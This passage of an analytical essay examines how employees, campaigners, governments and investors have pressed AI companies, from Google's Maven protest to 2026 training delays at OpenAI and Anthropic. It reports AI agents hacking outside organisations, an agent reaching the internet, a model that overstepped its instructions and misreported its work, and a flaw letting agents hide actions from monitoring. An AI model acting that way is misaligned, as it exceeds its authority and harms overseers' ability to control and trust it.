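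AI researchers were still hard to replace. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some of them packages worth more than $100 million. But researchers who wanted to avoid military work now had fewer employers to choose from, because OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had signed similar contracts with the Pentagon. Employees with scarce skills can put pressure on an employer by threatening to resign, but only if the employer believes that many of them will leave.

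A Google director resigned over the military contracts. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reported the departure in June. In October, two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, also resigned. Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the classified contract.

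*我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) summarises BBC interviews in which Liguori said that colleagues feared retaliation and that her contract in principle barred her from ever criticising Google. Google replied that it checks such contracts against its AI Principles, gives staff safe ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. A company can also absorb resignations spread over several months more easily than the sudden loss of a whole research team.

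### What the 2018 protest achieved

There is good evidence that the protest restrained Google for a time. The company dropped its plans to expand its work on Maven and kept its weapons pledge for more than six years, while its competitors took on military work. The business it lost turned out to be valuable. By 2025 the Pentagon had agreed to pay Palantir up to about $1.3 billion over five years for Maven software, or roughly $260 million a year. That is close to what Google's sales team had forecast in 2017, although Palantir's work differs from the image recognition Google provided.

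The Maven work continued without Google. The Pentagon had put another $100 million into the programme a month after the news broke, and by March 2019 reporters had linked it to Anduril. Amazon and others had competed for the original contract, so the Pentagon had alternatives. Google also helped with the handover. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), its senior vice-president Kent Walker told staff that another company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new contractor.

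The pledge also left Google free to sell a great deal to armed forces. It signed the Nimbus contract while the pledge was in force, and in 2022 it won a share of the Pentagon's replacement for JEDI, worth up to $9 billion across four companies. Google gave up some profitable AI work, but it kept other military sales and avoided a damaging fight with its researchers, so it may not have lost any profit overall.

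*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI systems, including Nimbus, and finds that successes were often partial or reversible. It advises campaigners to keep up the pressure after a company gives in. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so the study can't show how often such victories are reversed, but Google's pledge fits the pattern.

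How much the protest achieved also depends on its aim. The protesters wrote in their 2018 letter that "Google should not be in the business of war", and for several years they partly got their wish. The protest achieved much less for anyone who hoped to keep AI out of drone targeting. Losing Google may have delayed Maven or made its software worse for a while, but there is no good public evidence of either.

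## Frontier AI developers under pressure over safety

Since 2023, campaigners have asked frontier AI developers to build their main product more slowly, or to stop until they know how to control it. This would cost the companies far more than staying out of one kind of business, which is what Google's staff wanted their employer to do. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading AI start-ups, each held back models or training several times, for between about a week and four months, while their sales kept rising steeply.

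### The pause letter and the White House promises

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No laboratory stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

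The laboratories lost almost nothing by refusing to pause, while a laboratory that paused alone would have fallen behind the rest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a different reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says that slowing down "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the extra time well. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them to make later models safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to write laws. Amodei's company also had a commercial reason to keep going.

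The White House had more success with a more modest request, which did not require companies to slow down. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments, and nine others had joined by July 2024. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

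In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each of 16 companies using what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed about three quarters of the time. The whole team settled their disagreements. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple scored lowest with 13.

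The companies did best where keeping the promise suited them anyway. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The results section of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two thirds.)

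A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some high scores mean little, since companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling them. The study also can't show whether the promises changed companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better.

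That same July, OpenAI made a more expensive promise: to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. Both of its leaders had just left, and OpenAI had dissolved it. The company could use the same computers to build and run products, and nobody outside could see how it divided them.

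### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI should have been the AI company most able to put its mission ahead of profit. A non-profit board controlled it, owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which offered to hire them all. Many had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so they had a financial reason to oppose the dismissal as well as their loyalty to Altman. He returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

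OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman is an unclear test of non-profit control, because the directors did not say they had acted over safety. According to OpenAI, a law firm's later review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about safety or the pace of development. The board also barely explained itself to staff, who might have been more patient with a better explanation. Still, its legal power to choose a chief executive was of little use when the employees and the main investor could move the company's work elsewhere. OpenAI's employees were hard to replace, which gave them the same leverage that Google's employees had used to force their company to give up a contract, but they used it to bring back Altman, who had made OpenAI a commercial success.

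State officials later had more success than the board in restraining OpenAI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the plan in court. The non-profit still appoints the company's directors, although the restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits.

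### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy promising to stop training more powerful models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. Like DuPont with its pledge on CFCs, Anthropic would judge for itself whether the condition had been met, but it described its tests in much more detail than DuPont had.

Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models and plans for reducing them.

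The company argues that if a careful developer stops, careless ones will set the pace. In June 2026 it proposed a conditional pause instead. According to a summary from Fudan University, the company reasoned that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so laboratories in several countries should stop together and check on each other. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the software engineer who writes the blog Tech Trenches recalls dismissing this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival will always refuse.

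The argument may be right, but it could have been made just as well in 2023. The biggest change since then was that Anthropic had more to lose by keeping its promise. Its annualised revenue (current monthly sales multiplied by 12) had grown from about $100 million at the end of 2023 to $14 billion in February 2026, and its models were much closer to having the abilities that the policy was meant to guard against. American supermarkets had also found their promises on eggs harder to keep as the deadline approached.

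### Limits on military use

In the same week, Anthropic held to another commitment and lost a customer over it. It had a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon, which wanted to use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors from using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon for classified work.

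The contract was worth less than 2 percent of a year's revenue, but the label threatened much more. Anthropic told a court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked those actions, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation made under a different law.

The dispute may have helped the company. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend. By the end of July, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, according to Reuters.

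But Anthropic couldn't have counted on a surge of new customers when it refused, so its refusal may have been a real sacrifice of profit. It was risking billions over two uses that earned it very little. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's business that night, and Google, which had dropped its own weapons pledge a year earlier, followed in April. Conviction is therefore a more plausible explanation here than in most of the cases since CFCs. The main commercial explanation is that some of Anthropic's best researchers might have left if it had given in, because it recruits people who care about such limits.

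### Six delays in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies admitted that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents. OpenAI announced in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta reported one break-in, and Google reported three after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

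Incidents like these prompted three of the year's six delays.

| Company | What it held back | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | The model's skill at hacking | February to June |
| OpenAI | Some training, including its largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks for most of it; the largest run until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks in the summer |
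| OpenAI | Training and tool use by its most capable models | An agent reached the internet on 20 September | Until 1 October |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | The model overstepped its instructions | Never released; GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | No incident; a stricter standard | November to January at the earliest |

Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations first so they could fix weaknesses the model might help attackers find. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Anthropic was also short of computing power, so it might have struggled to offer a large new model to everyone anyway. Amodei said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year but was growing far faster.

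OpenAI's first pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company says it stopped this training for models it was preparing to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower measure, in which the company suspended the higher-risk environments where its models practised but continued other training.

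The September pause sounded the most drastic because OpenAI promised to stop nearly all work in which its most capable models used tools, but it lasted 11 days at most. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the models off from the internet, set teams of agents to try to break out, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The public learned this on 23 October. A day earlier, the non-profit evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported several more weaknesses, found in a review earlier in the year. One of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

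OpenAI said it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement followed in November. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved model.

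Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's initial training, the longest and most expensive stage, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend) and protect its weights from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has also moved more than 100 people from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. But smaller-scale research continues, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes, and will make up some of the lost time.

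Outsiders can't easily check this delay. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date and that the company alone decides when it is ready. But Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it was delaying the training by more than a month. A false statement there would expose it to lawsuits, so the blogger accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

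### What the delays cost, and why the companies accepted them

Neither company's growth has obviously suffered. OpenAI's annualised revenue was above $20 billion in 2025, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a figure near $70 billion at the end of September 2026. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

The companies might have grown even faster without the delays. If GPT-6.1 would have raised OpenAI's annual sales of $70 billion by 5 percent, a seven-week delay would have cost the company about $470 million in revenue, and less in profit. The lost revenue would be under 1 percent of annual sales. Losing a lead to a rival could cost far more, because businesses may build their software around whichever model is best. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week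 delay could matter.

A six-week delay matters less if the company is speeding up. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks and kept up the faster pace for the other 46, it would still advance nearly 1.8 times as far in a year as before.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company went public. The rise suggests that investors weren't very worried about the delay, but it doesn't show that they liked it. They already knew about it from the prospectus, and according to Tech Trenches, index funds had to buy the shares that day.

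OpenAI's pauses would have made sense to a company that cared only about money. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue after another incident. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry, a Senate inquiry was looking into the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI hoped to sell shares to the public. Dropping GPT-6.1 also looks like ordinary quality control, because few businesses want software that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. Some of OpenAI's leaders may also have been frightened by what they saw and acted out of conviction, but the company's financial interests favoured the same decisions.

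The commercial case for Anthropic's November delay is weaker but not absent. Stolen weights would let a rival copy its most valuable asset, and a reputation for caution attracts some customers and staff. But rivals were pressing on. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The Pentagon dispute and the Mythos delay give this claim some support, but the company kept selling new versions of Claude in September and November while it held back its next model.

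### Employees

AI researchers remain the people these companies most need to keep. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI could take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms within days, under pressure from current and former staff.

Before Amodei called for a slowdown, employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking for preparations that would make a slowdown possible if one became necessary. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how the debate over the letter became more urgent as details of the Hugging Face attack came out. For months, OpenAI had trained models that had access to a shared message board, and it noticed this only after the attack. In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Days later,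 Amodei published an essay that used the letter's name and linked to it.

The letter clearly influenced how Amodei described his plan, and the Google staff who opposed classified work got much less from their employer. But Amodei already half believed in what the letter asked for. The reasons he gives are the Hugging Face attack and how fast AI was helping to build better AI, and either might have been enough without the letter.

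Employees also put pressure on companies when they choose where to work. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices drew them to Anthropic, and that other companies then become "much more interested" in those practices. If so, this is a rare case of companies noticing a reward for good behaviour. A second post by thezvi, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, cautions that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not they care about them.

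### Protests, watchdogs and boycotts

Street protests have mostly been small. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, as did Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, to say he would stop developing frontier models if the other companies did. The strikes ended without concessions. In January 2026 an interviewer in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined in, and he said he thought so. His answer was close to what Trazzi had asked for, but it did not commit Google to anything, and there is no evidence that the strike prompted it.

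The Midas Project, a small American watchdog, borrows tactics from the campaigns against caged hens. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, had worked on corporate campaigns for animal welfare. The group compares AI companies' promises with their actions and publicises the gaps. In May 2025 it pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for a safety policy, which the company published three months later. AI developers sell much of their work to other businesses and worry less about consumers than a restaurant chain does. But they worry about regulators and recruits, who read this kind of criticism.

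A new law has made such scrutiny more useful. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework didn't require them in that case and that its wording was ambiguous. Before the law, the group could only have complained that the company had broken a promise. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than an hour's revenue for OpenAI. Companies can also write two sets of promises. According to thezvi, Anthropic has one framework for the law and a separate, fuller policy.

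Watchdog groups can also face legal demands from the companies they monitor. In 2025 OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit brought by Musk, subpoenaed the Midas Project for information about its funding and contacts. A small group can spend much of its time and money answering such a demand.

The largest user boycott followed OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Organisers of a campaign called QuitGPT claimed in early March 2026 that 1.5 million people had taken part, by cancelling subscriptions, signing up or spreading the word. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, so even if all of them had left, it would have lost one user in 600. But Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's employees were also objecting, and the Pentagon agreed to the change, so OpenAI gave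 up little by making it. The boycott was easy to join because a rival sold a similar product, as was the case with the Smith & Wesson boycott. It moved customers from one frontier developer to another and didn't slow either down.

### Investors

Shareholders have rarely pressed AI developers to be more careful. In 2023 OpenAI's investors wanted Sam Altman back after the board fired him. Anthropic's prospectus described its safety measures as a risk to investors because they "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Investors still bought $81 billion of shares in the largest public offering on record. Because the risk was disclosed to them, the company's managers have some protection if they later put safety first.

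Going public could also weaken a developer's resolve on safety, since managers would see the market react to each decision the same day. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its listing while it worked on safety. The delay kept the company from that daily market pressure for a while, but it also spared it from selling shares just after a series of embarrassing incidents.

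### A slowdown that nearly everyone endorsed

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Developers would first let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic only to the first step. He asked for government support for the second because competition law might forbid such an agreement, as Brazilian growers had argued about the soy moratorium.

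The four biggest laboratories are bitter rivals, but they all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. He suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety and security concerns. He has a point if companies already hold back unsafe models for their own reasons, but such delays last only as long as each company thinks it can afford them.

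On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court, and it sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. Companies can take these steps, like those they committed to in 2023, and keep competing.

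Anthropic is already giving evaluators less than it promised. METR's staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees, which is more than outsiders could do before. But thezvi writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives evaluators the full access an employee has, because both have trade secrets to protect. That reason is understandable, but Anthropic could have foreseen it when it made the promise.

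Amodei's second essay adds a rule on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear chain reaction from running away. He wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's own wait. Anthropic's rule also exempts safety research, so the company has to decide what qualifies as safety research. A few hours after the essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

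### The case for leaving it to governments

Amodei now says that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law", according to UA.News. One critic, Karpf (2026), agrees with him in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan written by the leading company. The leader gains if everyone slows down at once, because the others can't catch up. The details of Amodei's plan therefore deserve close scrutiny, although a rule that protects its author's lead can still be a good one.

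Other critics distrust the government more. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, wrote that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also fears that Amodei's rules would shut out new competitors because only companies with many lawyers could comply. The rules would apply to frontier developers, which can afford lawyers, but a start-up trying to become one would face the same costs with less money.

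*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the most detailed argument for acting through governments. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, wants governments to be able to forbid training runs above a certain size. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, housed in a few large data centres that inspectors could find. Running the finished model takes only a few chips, and anyone with the weights can copy it. It would therefore be much easier for regulators to prevent a dangerous model from being trained than to contain it afterwards.

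By the same reasoning, a pause by one company achieves little. Researchers elsewhere keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At those rates, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 170 to 3,300 in a year, even if Anthropic or OpenAI paused.

Governments face a similar problem to companies, since a country that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Barnett concludes that lasting restraint would need international inspections so that each state could confirm the others were complying. In September, days after Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. These steps fall far short of inspecting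 each other's data centres.
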